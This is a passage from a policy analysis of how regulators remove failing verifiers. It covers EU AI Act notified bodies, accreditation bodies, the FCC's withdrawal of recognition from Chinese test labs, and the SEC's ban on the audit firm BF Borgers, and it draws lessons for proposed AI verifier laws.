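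A public authority does the notified body's work for biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities. General-purpose models such as Claude or GPT do not need a certificate from a notified body, and the Commission's AI Office supervises their developers directly. The EU's rules on notified bodies are therefore a more detailed template for removing an AI verifier than any of the American laws, but they do not cover the frontier models that those laws mainly address.

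Articles 28 to 35 determine who can be a notified body and who oversees it. Each member state names a notifying authority, which assesses applicants, designates them and monitors them afterward. According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification*, the authority officially notifies the Commission and the other member states once it has verified and designated a body. They then have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited, and two months if it relied on other evidence.

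A notified body must be independent of its client and the client's competitors, and it may not sell consulting services that could compromise its judgment. It must have enough in-house experts to check subcontractors' work, for which it remains fully responsible. It must give the notifying authority its documents on request, including those from clients. It must also report the certificates it issues, refuses, restricts, suspends or withdraws. An authority could therefore notice if a body never refused a certificate, which California's agency will find hard to do.

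The AI Act omits two lessons from PIP. It requires periodic audits of a client's quality system but does not mention unannounced ones, and it does not provide for joint assessments by several countries. The lack of surprise visits may matter less for software, since an auditor can ask for logs and test the system remotely. But a dishonest company could still show the auditor a different version from the one it sells, and advance notice would make that easier.

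### How a notified body loses its designation

Article 36 sets out the ordinary process, which has applied since August 2, 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Article 36*. It begins when the notifying authority has "sufficient reason" to think a body no longer meets the requirements or is neglecting its duties.

1. The authority must investigate without delay. Unlike California's agency, it has no discretion to ignore a credible problem.
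2. It tells the notified body what the objections are and lets it respond.
3. If it concludes that the objections are justified, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, depending on how serious the failure is.
4. It immediately informs the Commission and the other member states.
5. The notified body has 10 days to tell the clients concerned.

The third step avoids the main weakness of the FRONTIER Act, under which a verifier could lose its whole license over a late opinion. The EU authority must act, but it can choose a response that fits the fault. If a body assesses face recognition well and emotion recognition badly, the authority can restrict its designation to face recognition, and its face recognition clients need not find a new assessor. Article 99 also allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of some of a notified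 body's duties.

The process gives the notified body a chance to state its views but no right to a hearing or to a period for correcting the fault, and it sets no deadline for finishing the investigation. The authority can suspend the body only after reaching a conclusion, so unless national law adds an emergency power, a body suspected of selling certificates could keep issuing them while officials gather evidence. Any appeal against the authority's decision also depends on national law.

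Article 37 covers cases where a national authority does not act. A certificate issued in one member state is valid in all of them, so one lenient authority can put people at risk across the EU. The Commission must investigate if there is reason to doubt a notified body's competence, and the national authority must supply the relevant information when asked. If the Commission finds that the body does not meet the requirements, it first asks the member state to correct the problem. If the member state does not, the Commission may itself suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation, after putting its draft decision to a committee of member state representatives.

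This useful safeguard has no equivalent in the American laws, but it is unlikely to be quick. The Commission has to complete its own investigation, wait for the national authority to respond and then consult the committee, and the Act sets no time limit for any of these steps. The notified body could then challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

### What happens to the certificates

When a notified body loses all or part of its designation, its notifying authority must secure the body's files and assess the effect on the certificates the body has issued. Older EU laws covered much less. For example, *Article 36 Changes to notifications*, from the 2013 directive on recreational boats, has rules for the removed body's files but does not specify how long its certificates remain valid.

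The authority has three months to report its findings to the Commission and the other member states. It must order the body to suspend or withdraw any certificates that were "unduly issued", a phrase the Act does not define. A definition would help in cases like PIP, where TÜV Rheinland followed the usual procedure and certified a product that did not match its file. One could say the certificate was wrong from the start, or that the certifier issued it properly on false information. Under the AI Act, the first reading would oblige the certifier to suspend or withdraw such a certificate within a reasonable period set by the authority. The second might leave it in force until someone challenged it on other grounds.

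It is also odd that the removed body has to cancel its own certificates. If it is bankrupt or refuses to cooperate, the authority in the client's country will have to step in, which the Act allows where there is a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

Properly issued certificates can remain valid for a while after a notified body leaves its role. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 36 Changes to Notifications* sets out the conditions, which depend on how the body left.

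| What happened to the notified body | What keeps a sound certificate valid | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended or restricted | Its authority confirms within one month that there is no risk and sets a timetable for fixing the fault | While the suspension or restriction lasts |
| Suspended or restricted (alternative) | Its authority confirms that it will issue no relevant certificates in the meantime, and either it or a temporary replacement monitors the existing ones | While the suspension or restriction lasts |
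| Designation withdrawn | The authority in the client's country confirms that there is no risk, and another notified body takes immediate responsibility | Nine months, with possible extensions |
| Closed by its own choice | Another notified body agrees in writing to take responsibility | Up to nine months |

Under California's law, an auditor might escape an investigation by letting its registration lapse. The EU rule in the last row avoids this loophole. A body that plans to stop must give a year's notice, and the authority must then withdraw its designation. The withdrawal triggers a review of the body's certificates, so it cannot avoid that review by resigning. Its clients have less time afterward, because the replacement body must complete a full assessment within nine months and Article 36 allows no extension for voluntary closures. The year's notice makes up for this, unless the body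 collapses too suddenly to give it.

### A withdrawal from start to finish

Suppose Corvane, a fictional Dutch notified body, has certified a Spanish company's system for spotting banned fans in stadium crowds. The company applied only part of the relevant EU standard, so it cannot assess itself. In early 2029 the Dutch authority finds that Corvane has been copying test results from one client's file to another's.

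| Date | Event | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| January 15, 2029 | Dutch authority sends Corvane its objections | None |
| March 1, 2029 | Authority withdraws the designation and informs the Commission and member states | Immediately after the decision |
| March 11, 2029 | Last day for Corvane to tell its clients | 10 days |
| June 1, 2029 | Authority's report on Corvane's certificates is due | Three months |
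| December 1, 2029 | Sound certificates expire unless Spain extends them | Nine months |
| March 1, 2030 | New notified body must have finished its assessment; a first extension also ends | 12 months |

If Corvane copied the Spanish company's results, the certificate was unduly issued and none of the transition rules apply. Corvane must suspend or withdraw it within the "reasonable period" that the Dutch authority sets. The Spanish company cannot keep selling its system based on tests that nobody ran, even if it did nothing wrong.

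If the results are genuine, the company must get the Spanish authority to confirm that the system poses no risk, and another notified body to confirm that it will take immediate responsibility for the system. Article 36 sets no deadline for either confirmation, so the certificate's status is uncertain from March 1 until both arrive. However, the wording that certificates "shall remain valid" suggests that there would be no gap in validity once the conditions had been met. A cautious company would contact other notified bodies on the day it heard the news.

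The new body has 12 months, until March 2030, to finish its assessment, but the certificate expires after nine months, in December 2029. If the assessment takes 11 months, the company needs an extension, which Spain may grant or refuse.

It is also unclear how far Spain could extend the certificate. Article 36 allows additional periods of three months "which shall not exceed 12 months in total". If this limit applies only to the extensions, as the literal wording suggests, the certificate could last until December 1, 2030, 21 months after the withdrawal. If it covers the whole period since the withdrawal, the certificate could last only until March 1, 2030. The first reading fits the grammar better, but the extra time would seldom help a client whose new assessor was late, because the transition also depends on completing the assessment within 12 months.

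That deadline may be too short if many clients move at once. Medical device certificates took 13 to 18 months during the shortage, although an assessor taking over an existing file might work faster. Suppose Corvane had 60 clients with sound certificates and the remaining notified bodies could together complete 30 extra assessments in a year. Half the clients would lose their certificates even if their systems were safe and Spain and the other countries cooperated fully. An authority that foresaw this might prefer to suspend Corvane, since a suspension keeps certificates valid for longer. That could be a reasonable way to give clients more time, but it would allow a dishonest firm to be reinstated.

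A client that sells a biometric system could also apply the EU standards in full and assess its own system from then on. This would protect the client from the shortage, but the public would lose an outside check because the checker was dishonest.

### Appealing against a notified body's decision

A client may also have a dispute with a notified body that is still in good standing. Under the European Commission's *Article 44*, a certificate lasts at most four years for biometric systems and five for AI in regulated products. If the notified body finds during that time that the system no longer meets the requirements, it can set a deadline for the client to fix the problem. If the client misses it, the body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, taking account of proportionality, and give its reasons.

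The client can then appeal, because Article 44 requires that an appeal procedure "shall be available". The article does not specify who must provide the procedure, how long the client has to use it or whether the certificate stays in force during the appeal. An older EU directive, quoted in *Article 35 Appeal against decisions of notified bodies*, was a little clearer, since it required member states to ensure that an appeal existed.

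A client will probably start with the notified body's own appeals process. Accredited certifiers normally must have one where the people who made the decision do not hear the appeal. If the appeal fails, the client can go to a national court. The client should ask for the notified body's full reasons, because they will be the best guide to whether an appeal is worth the cost.

The client could instead take its system to another notified body, since Article 43 lets it choose any of them. This is less attractive under the AI Act than it was for the banks that shopped around for credit ratings before 2008, because notified bodies must tell each other which certificates they have refused, suspended or withdrawn. The second body would therefore know about the first one's decision, though it could still disagree. The client also may not submit the same application to two bodies at once.

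Article 44 does not limit appeals to the notified body's client, so a competitor or a civil rights group might try to appeal against a certificate that the body should have refused. But it would first have to learn why the body granted the certificate, and the file is confidential. Anyone who thinks a system breaks the rules can also complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products on sale. That route is more promising for the public because the regulator can examine the system and does not have to prove that the notified body was careless.

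### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act to delay its rules for high-risk systems. The start date for biometrics and other listed uses moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national conformity assessment systems as reasons for the change.

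Articles 36 and 37 stayed the same, but other changes affect how they will work. A new annex sorts AI systems into codes, with separate ones for remote biometric identification, emotion recognition, generative AI and newer technologies such as AI agents. The Commission can update the list of codes as the technology changes. A notified body is designated only for the codes it has applied for and shown it can handle, which should make it easier to restrict a designation precisely.

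The Omnibus also makes the AI Office responsible for certifying certain high-risk systems that need an outside check, including some whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Commission must entrust these assessments to notified bodies and can end a body's assignment "with immediate effect" if the work is inadequate. The provider pays the notified body, but the Commission chooses it, a separation that was part of the reform that worked in Gujarat. A body that lost such an assignment would keep its designation and its other clients unless the notifying authority also acted.

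To avoid another shortage, the EU made it easier for certifiers of medical devices and other regulated products to be designated under the AI Act. They can file one application to assess both the products and the AI in them where the product law provides for it. Until January 2028, they may also assess that AI without a separate designation if their existing approval covered key AI Act requirements on independence and competence.

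If one of these bodies does poor work on AI, the authority has no AI Act designation to withdraw and would probably have to act under the law for the product. The body might then lose its right to certify pacemakers because it tested an algorithm badly, or keep its right to assess both pacemakers and AI because its work on pacemakers was good. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examines the wider issue of how the requirements for an assessor depend on the procedure the Act assigns to a system.

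It is also unclear when this arrangement ends. The preamble to the Omnibus gives these bodies 18 months from July 27, 2026, but the article only requires them to apply for designation by January 28, 2028. A body whose application was still pending in February 2028 could argue that it may continue. If it may not, there could be a gap just before the rules for AI in products take effect that August.

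As of December 2026, the AI Act probably has very few notified bodies, possibly none. DEKRA, a German testing company, has announced that the Dutch accreditation council accredited it to assess biometric AI systems. Accreditation is strong evidence of competence, but a member state still has to designate DEKRA and notify the Commission before DEKRA can issue certificates under the Act. Team-NB, an association of medical notified bodies, expected that designation procedures might start only in early 2027, once the EU and its member states had adopted the necessary rules.

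Team-NB warned that this would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess medical AI before the August 2028 deadline. It speaks for companies that would benefit from an easier route to designation, but experience with medical devices supports its concern, since the first redesignation under the new regulation came about 20 months after it entered into force. If only two or three bodies are ready in 2028, Article 36's transition rules will be of little use to the clients of a body that is removed, because those rules all depend on another notified body having the capacity to take over.

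## Accredited laboratories and the FCC's withdrawals of recognition

Private laboratories and certifiers usually show that they are competent by obtaining accreditation, as DEKRA did before any EU designation. An accreditation body keeps checking their work and can withdraw the accreditation. Governments often require accreditation and then add their own approval, as does the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phones and other radio devices. Since 2025 the FCC has refused or withdrawn recognition for more than 20 laboratories because of who owns or controls them, regardless of the quality of their tests.

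### How accreditation bodies supervise laboratories and certifiers

The international standard for accreditation bodies is ISO/IEC 17011. Each accreditation has a scope, which lists the tests or types of certification it covers, and runs in cycles of at most five years. During a cycle, the accreditation body does the following:

- It assesses a sample of the scope at least every two years, normally on site. Its assessors read files and also watch staff carry out tests or audits.
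- It reassesses the organization before the cycle ends.
- It investigates complaints, and can make an extra visit if a complaint or a change in the organization raises doubts.
- It can reduce the scope, suspend the accreditation or withdraw it if the organization no longer meets the requirements. If there is evidence of fraud or deliberate concealment, it must begin the withdrawal process.
- It hears appeals, which people who took no part in the original decision must decide.

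California's AB 1405 requires no such routine visits.

The weakness is again that laboratories pay the bodies that accredit them. EU law limits the problem by allowing each member state only one national accreditation body. The United States has several, and the FCC recognizes four for laboratories in the country. A laboratory that finds one too strict can apply to another.

ISO/IEC 17011 gives little guidance on work that an organization did before it lost its accreditation. Whether that work remains valid depends on its kind. A test report records a measurement made on a particular day, so it can remain accurate after the laboratory closes. A management system certificate requires the certifier to return and check that the client still follows its procedures. International rules therefore give the clients of a certifier that has lost its accreditation six months to move to another one,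 or less if the certificate expires sooner. The EU's AI Act allows nine months.

### Who checks the accreditation bodies

Accreditation bodies evaluate one another. About every four years, a team from several countries visits an accreditation body, reads its files and goes along to watch its assessors work. A body that passes can join an international arrangement whose members accept each other's accreditations, so that a manufacturer doesn't need a new test for every country. One organization ran the arrangement for laboratories and another ran the one for certifiers, until the two merged into the Global Accreditation Cooperation at the start of 2026.

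An accreditation body that fails an evaluation can lose its membership, and foreign customers and regulators may then stop accepting results from the laboratories it accredits. The threat is serious, and the evaluators are experts who know where to look for problems. But they also know that peers will evaluate their own organization in a few years, which gives them a reason to be lenient. No government has to approve the result, although EU law requires national accreditation bodies to take part.

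### Accreditation for certifiers of AI management systems

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, extends this system to AI. It applies to certifiers that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how an organization should manage its AI through policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and records. ISO/IEC 42006 adds to the general rules for certifiers of management systems by covering, for example, what auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit needs.

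Anthropic's certificate is an example of how these levels of oversight work. The certification firm Schellman audited Anthropic against ISO/IEC 42001, and ANAB, a US accreditation body, accredits Schellman. If Schellman did poor work, ANAB could suspend Schellman or withdraw only its accreditation for AI management systems. If ANAB ignored the problem, other accreditation bodies might notice when they next evaluate ANAB.

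AI already has a working procedure for removing a verifier, but it applies to a fairly modest kind of verification. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has a system for managing risks, not that its models are safe. A firm could audit procedures very well without knowing how to test whether a model helps with biological weapons. Testing laboratories have a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17025, under which they are expected to use validated methods. Many questions about AI systems have no such method yet, so an accreditation body would struggle to judge the tests that matter most for frontier models.

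### The FCC's ownership rules

Before most wireless devices can go on sale in the United States, a recognized laboratory must test them and a private certification body must approve the results. The FCC recognizes both, along with the bodies that accredit laboratories. In May 2025 it adopted new grounds for withdrawing recognition, which took effect on September 8.

The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2025) bars any laboratory, certification body or accreditation body that a "prohibited entity" owns, controls or directs. Prohibited entities include the governments of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, and companies on several US security lists. A stake of 10% counts as ownership. An organization can also be removed if a prohibited entity with a smaller stake, or none, has power over its important decisions,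 such as choosing senior managers or approving the budget.

Each organization must declare that no prohibited entity owns or controls it and report every shareholder with 5% or more. The FCC publishes these reports. A missing or false declaration is a separate ground for removal, so the FCC does not have to trace a complicated ownership structure if it can show the laboratory misdescribed it.

A Chinese industry association argued that accreditation under ISO standards should be enough. The FCC replied that those standards should be "a floor, not a ceiling". A2LA, a US accreditation body, objected that its assessors are technical experts and cannot trace shareholders. The FCC partly accepted this objection by having laboratories make their own declarations and holding an accreditation body responsible only for what it knew or should have known.

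ANAB, an accreditation body, asked whether it would lose recognition for belonging to the same international arrangements as government bodies from China. The FCC had first proposed a test of "affiliation", which might have covered this, but in the final rules it used ownership, direction and control instead. It applied those tests to accreditation bodies because a hostile government that could not own a laboratory might otherwise buy the organization that accredits it.

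### Two chances to reply

The FCC started proceedings against seven laboratories on the day the rules took effect, and the recognition of four others had expired since it adopted the rules (FCC, 2025). Later that month it refused to renew the recognition of others, according to CAICT, a Chinese government research institute that runs one of the laboratories. By June 2026 the FCC had denied or withdrawn recognition in 23 cases, according to its announcement *In Latest 'Bad Labs' Move, Chairman Carr Announces Enforcement Action* (2026). At least one more followed in November.

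A laboratory that still had its recognition got two chances to respond. The FCC first sent a notice of its intentions and allowed at least 30 days for a reply. If the reply did not persuade the FCC, it formally opened a proceeding and invited a second reply, for which the laboratories in the February 2026 cases had 35 days. The FCC then decided on the written record.

| | CTTL, Beijing | TÜV Rheinland/CCIC, Ningbo | SGS Shenzhen |
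|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state ownership | 100% | 49% | 15% |
| First notice | September 8, 2025 | September 8, 2025 | May 11, 2026 |
| First reply | October 14, 2025 | October 11, 2025 | June 12, 2026 |
| Proceeding opened | October 24, 2025 | October 24, 2025 | July 20, 2026 |
| Recognition withdrawn | February 12, 2026 | February 12, 2026 | November 13, 2026 |

The process took about five months for the first two laboratories and six for SGS Shenzhen, and all three could keep testing devices in the meantime. If a state-owned laboratory is a threat to national security, that is a long time to leave it with access to unreleased products. But the laboratories received more procedure than the FRONTIER Act would guarantee an AI verifier, and this did not stop the FCC from acting.

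Expiry dates made it easier for the FCC to remove laboratories. CTTL's recognition would have ended in July 2026 and the Ningbo laboratory's in June, so the FCC ended them only about five months early. In other cases it refused to renew recognition. California's SB 813 sets no term for an IVO's designation, so the agency might not have the option of refusing renewal.

### The laboratories' objections

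CTTL, CAICT's laboratory, did not dispute that the Chinese state owns it. According to the FCC's *Order Withdrawing Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026), CTTL argued that the decision was political and discriminatory, that no evidence cast doubt on its competence, and that its work had never led to a security incident. The FCC answered that it had settled the policy when it wrote the rules. CTTL's record made no difference because the only relevant fact was state ownership, which it had admitted.

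The Ningbo laboratory had a better argument. It is a joint venture between CCIC, a Chinese state-owned company, and the TÜV Rheinland group, whose German certifier kept its EU designation after the PIP scandal. The laboratory said the German side controlled it. It asked the FCC to make an exception where a foreign adversary "does not and cannot exercise any actual control", and to identify any specific risk so that the laboratory could address it.

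In the FCC's order of the same title for Ningbo, the 49% stake was enough to decide the case, but the FCC also reviewed the company's articles of association. CCIC appointed two of the five directors and one of the two deputy general managers. Some decisions, including how much authority the managers had, required a unanimous board, which gave CCIC's directors a veto. The laboratory had described these vetoes as limited to exceptional events such as insolvency, but the FCC noted that this was hard to reconcile with the articles.

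The withdrawal of SGS Shenzhen's recognition is the hardest to justify. A Swiss testing group owns 85% of the laboratory, and a state shareholder owns the other 15%. The laboratory said in its *Response of SGS-CSTC Standards Technical Services Co., Ltd. (Shenzhen)* that the Swiss side appoints seven of the ten directors, that ordinary decisions need only a majority, and that the state shareholder has no access to laboratory systems. It argued that the FCC's 10% ownership threshold was only meant as a proxy for influence, and asked the FCC to consider all the circumstances, as it had in older cases about who controlled a company. According to D'Attaray (2026), in *FCC Removes Chinese Lab From Device Testing Program Over State-Owned Stake*, the FCC found that the 15% stake exceeded the threshold and that nothing in the replies changed this.

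SGS Shenzhen has a point, because the FCC had called the threshold a "reasonable proxy" for control, and the proxy is wrong if direct evidence shows that a shareholder has no control. The FCC argues that examining every laboratory individually would be slow and create uncertainty for companies. A fixed threshold is also hard to lobby against. But the FCC could have kept the threshold and still given a laboratory with a small state shareholder a few months to buy out the stake. A2LA had asked for such a chance during the rulemaking. The rules do invite laboratories to correct "apparent deficiencies", but they allow only 30 days, which is very little time to renegotiate a joint venture.

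AI laws could set a similar threshold by barring any developer from owning 10% or more of a verifier and requiring public reports of any stake above 5%. Such a rule would be much easier to apply than the undefined "financial interest" standard in the Illinois law.

However, copying the FCC's whole definition would be a mistake, because it also covers any organization whose activities someone else finances "in whole or in majority part". A verifier with only two clients would be covered unless both paid exactly the same amount, so the rule could disqualify most potential frontier AI verifiers.

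### Devices the laboratories had already tested

The FCC refuses only tests that a laboratory performs after it loses recognition. Earlier results still count, and devices that relied on them can stay on sale. This matters to manufacturers because CTTL's tests had contributed to thousands of certifications since 2007, and SGS Shenzhen had handled more than a thousand devices. Similarly, if a certification body loses recognition, the certifications it granted remain valid unless the FCC specifically sets them aside.

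This policy is in some tension with the reasons for removal. The FCC worried that a hostile owner might make a laboratory overlook faults or manipulate results. If that worry was justified, the old reports deserved at least a review, which the orders did not require. Still, the FCC did not accuse a laboratory of falsifying anything in either February order, and withdrawing thousands of products on suspicion would have punished companies that had used a laboratory the government recognized. Retesting a random sample of the products would have been a sensible compromise.

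In a June 2026 case, the FCC found that 33 device approvals had apparently relied on identical reports from SLG-CPC, a laboratory in Dongguan, often for entirely different products. SLG-CPC admitted submitting falsified reports and blamed its review procedures. The FCC opened a proceeding to withdraw the laboratory's recognition. This case calls for a different answer because the past reports are themselves the problem, and letting them stand would leave devices on the market that nobody had properly tested.

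The fraud came to light partly because the reports were in one place. Certification bodies must send the FCC the test data they rely on, and much of it becomes public when a device is approved. Someone can therefore compare reports from different clients and find fraud that an accreditation body may easily miss when it samples reports every two years. California's agency could not make this comparison for AI audits without first collecting the reports from clients. A requirement to file the reports confidentially with the agency would solve this problem.

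### Removing most of the market at once

Manufacturers could replace one laboratory fairly easily by sending their devices to another. In 2025 the FCC refused industry requests for a longer transition and called concerns about disruption speculative. Its next step will affect far more companies. *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the FCC voted unanimously on October 29, 2026, to stop recognizing any laboratory in China, and that Chinese laboratories had tested more than 82% of the new devices it approved in 2025.

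The ban covers laboratories, certification bodies and accreditation bodies in all countries that do not give US laboratories reciprocal treatment, whoever owns them. This time the FCC allowed a transition of about two years, until December 1, 2028. Laboratories outside those countries tested less than 18% of new devices in 2025. If the number of new devices stays the same, they will have to test more than five times as many. US laboratories test about 4% of new devices, according to *FCC bans Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026).

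To encourage other laboratories to expand, the FCC created a fast track in April for devices tested in the United States or in countries with a suitable agreement (FCC, 2026). China's commerce ministry predicts higher costs and slower product launches, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to revoke FCC restrictions on China-based testing, certification bodies* (2026). The ministry is defending an industry that stands to lose a lot of business, but its prediction is plausible. The EU's experience with medical devices suggests that two years may be too short to replace so much capacity, although measuring a phone's radio emissions is much more routine than assessing a heart valve.

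### The Cyber Trust Mark without a lead administrator

The FCC had a different problem with the US Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label for internet-connected products such as cameras and thermostats. Private administrators are supposed to decide which products may carry the label, while a lead administrator coordinates them and recommends technical standards and test procedures. The FCC conditionally approved 11 administrators but chose only one lead administrator, the US testing company UL Solutions.

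| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 14, 2024 | FCC creates the labeling program |
| December 4, 2024 | FCC selects UL Solutions as lead administrator |
| June 2025 | FCC's investigation of UL Solutions becomes public, and the program pauses |
| December 19, 2025 | UL Solutions resigns |
| January 27 to February 24, 2026 | FCC accepts applications from new administrators |
| April 13, 2026 | FCC selects the ioXt Alliance as lead administrator |
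| October 27, 2026 | FCC proposes further rules for the program |

Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026) reports that the investigation concerned UL Solutions' joint venture with a Chinese company and its testing sites in China. The FCC's first actions against laboratories that September included UL-CCIC, one of UL Solutions' ventures. The venture had existed for two decades, so the FCC could have looked into it before choosing UL Solutions. That would have taken far less work than starting again a year later.

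The FCC never formally removed UL Solutions. According to Briefly's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program*, the company wrote that it had delivered many of the "foundational elements" of the role and resigned effective the date of its letter. The resignation spared both sides a contested proceeding, but it also meant the FCC did not have to explain publicly whether the ties to China were disqualifying. Another testing company with a Chinese joint venture would therefore have learned little about whether it could apply.

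The post was vacant for almost four months before the FCC chose ioXt, a US nonprofit that sets standards for connected devices and certifies them (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Picks ioXt Alliance to Head Cyber Trust Mark Program*, 2026). The program lost about ten months, counting from the pause in June 2025.

The vacancy explains only part of the delay. In October 2026, officials were still working on testing requirements, and Olivia Trusty, the commissioner in charge, hoped that labeled products would reach shoppers within a year (DiMolfetta, 2026, *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*). The FCC is also taking comments until December 23 on a plan to require manufacturers to renew their certifications every three years (*FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products*, 2026).

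UL Solutions left before the program started, so no shopper lost a valid label. A vacancy after launch would have been worse because manufacturers would have depended on the lead administrator for up-to-date tests. The FCC could have reduced this risk by naming one of the other administrators as a deputy who could take over. Requiring a year's notice, as the EU does of notified bodies, would have helped less, because it would have kept UL Solutions in charge of a security program while the FCC was investigating whether it could be trusted to run one.

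## Audit firms and the loss of the right to audit public companies

Publicly traded companies in the United States must have an outside accounting firm audit their accounts every year. As with most AI verification, the client chooses and pays the firm that checks it. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 as a dedicated regulator for these audit firms, and it inspects samples of their work. But the PCAOB's supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), permanently barred the audit firm BF Borgers in May 2024, leaving more than 170 public companies without an auditor.

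### Why Congress created the PCAOB

The energy company Enron hid large debts in outside partnerships and went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from selling it other services, so it had a lot to lose by being strict. Andersen employees shredded Enron documents as the SEC began to investigate.

At the time, the large audit firms reviewed one another's quality controls. Deloitte's favorable report on Andersen came out in January 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy. Accreditation bodies still evaluate one another in much the same way.

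The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 replaced these reviews with the PCAOB, a nonprofit corporation. Public companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, and the SEC appoints its board and approves its rules and budget. The Act also moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of independent directors, though the company still pays the auditor.

### From registration to revocation

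A firm must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) before it can audit a public company. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the PCAOB to inspect firms with more than 100 public clients every year and those with 100 or fewer at least once every three years. Inspectors choose audits that look risky and review only parts of each, according to the PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections* and its inspection reports.

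Each inspection report has two parts. The first is public and describes audits in which the firm did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion. The second criticizes the firm's quality controls, and the PCAOB has to keep it secret for 12 months. If the firm fixes the problems in that time, the criticism never becomes public.

A bad inspection does not in itself cost a firm its registration. For that, the PCAOB has to bring a disciplinary case under section 105 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act:

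1. The PCAOB notifies the firm of specific charges and gives it a hearing, which is normally closed to the public.
2. If it proves a violation, it can censure the firm, order training or impose a fine. It can suspend or revoke registration, or limit what the firm does, only for intentional or reckless conduct or for repeated negligence.
3. The firm can ask the SEC for a review, which automatically puts the sanction on hold. The SEC can cancel, reduce or increase it.
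4. The firm can then appeal to a federal court.

This is much more protection than the FRONTIER Act would give an AI verifier, but it has a drawback for clients. The PCAOB cannot announce a sanction while the sanction is on hold, so a company could hire a firm without knowing that the PCAOB had already decided to revoke the firm's registration.

Inspections also depend on authentic records. The PCAOB disciplined an accountant named Maughan, who had given inspectors altered and backdated documents in both 2020 and 2023 (PCAOB, 2025). Maughan led every public company audit at his firm, so nobody else there was in a position to correct him.

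The PCAOB has let some barred accountants return to registered firms. It barred Edward Turner in December 2006 and let him return in June 2009, according to an order that FTI Consulting (2026) reproduces.

The SEC has a separate power to bar accountants from practicing before it. Public companies must file their audited accounts with the SEC, so a barred firm can no longer audit those companies.

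### What the deficiency rates measure

The PCAOB calls an audit deficient if the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Across all inspected firms, it found deficiencies in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to a PCAOB press release.

The four largest firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, do better than average. Thomson Reuters reports that their combined rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024. Flook (2026) reports that it dropped to 8% in 2025. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%.

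Two Democratic senators, Warren and Whitehouse, exaggerated when they wrote that investors deciding whether to trust an audit "essentially face a coin flip". Inspectors pick riskier audits, and a deficient audit does not mean that the accounts are wrong. Peirce (2023), an SEC commissioner, asked instead whether the deficiency rates combine serious failures with minor "foot faults".

The sudden improvement at the largest firms is also hard to interpret. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), the recent trend would have produced a rate of about 17%. The PCAOB published a staff study to explain the previous year's improvement, but it did not publish one for this drop, which was much larger.

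Either better audits or more lenient inspectors would lower the rate, and the PCAOB's leadership changed in 2025. To check for leniency, a second team could inspect some of the same audits without seeing the first team's findings, much as the researchers in Gujarat repeated pollution readings. Any agency that inspects AI verifiers will have the same difficulty interpreting its own figures.

### How BF Borgers faked its audits

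BF Borgers worked from a single-story building in suburban Denver. Foley, writing in the Financial Times, reported that it had 50 staff, ten of them certified public accountants, and the eighth-largest client list of any US audit firm. Its owner, Benjamin Borgers, had signed more than 140 audit opinions in the past year. About 84% of the firm's clients traded outside the main exchanges (Beyoud, White and Iacone, 2024, *Trump Media's accounting firm has a 100% deficiency rate*).

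To handle so much work, Borgers told staff to copy the paperwork from a client's previous audit, change the dates and file it as new, SEC (2024) found. The papers recorded planning meetings that never happened. A firm may not issue an audit report without a second reviewer's approval, and the papers recorded that approval too, but the firm often had no such reviewer. According to the law firm Debevoise (2024), one employee entered the sign-offs for the auditor, the partner and the reviewer within seconds of one another.

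The SEC counted more than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023 that contained noncompliant work by the audit firm BF Borgers. These were at least 75% of the filings that used the firm's work, and the firm had 369 clients with filings in that period. BF Borgers agreed to pay $12 million and its owner $2 million, and both accepted permanent bans without admitting or denying the findings.

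Because they settled, the ban took effect on May 3, 2024, the day the SEC announced it. A contested case could have taken years. But the order did not address the firm's work for private companies. The firm's website was still advertising its expertise in July, as the former PCAOB official Chris Vanover pointed out in Bloomberg Law's *BF Borgers Collapse Reveals Uncomfortable Truth About Accounting* (2024).

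### What the clients had to redo

The SEC's *Staff Statement on Issuer Disclosure and Reporting Obligations* (2024) came out on the same day and treated past and future filings differently.

- **Annual reports** filed from then on could not include an audit by BF Borgers, and a new auditor had to audit every year they covered. A small company normally presents two years of accounts, so its report for 2024 also needed a new audit of 2023.
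- **Quarterly reports** needed a new review of every quarter they presented, including the one from the previous year used for comparison.
- **Pending share offerings** could not go ahead until a new auditor had replaced BF Borgers' work.
- **Earlier filings** could stand unless the company found something in them that needed correcting.

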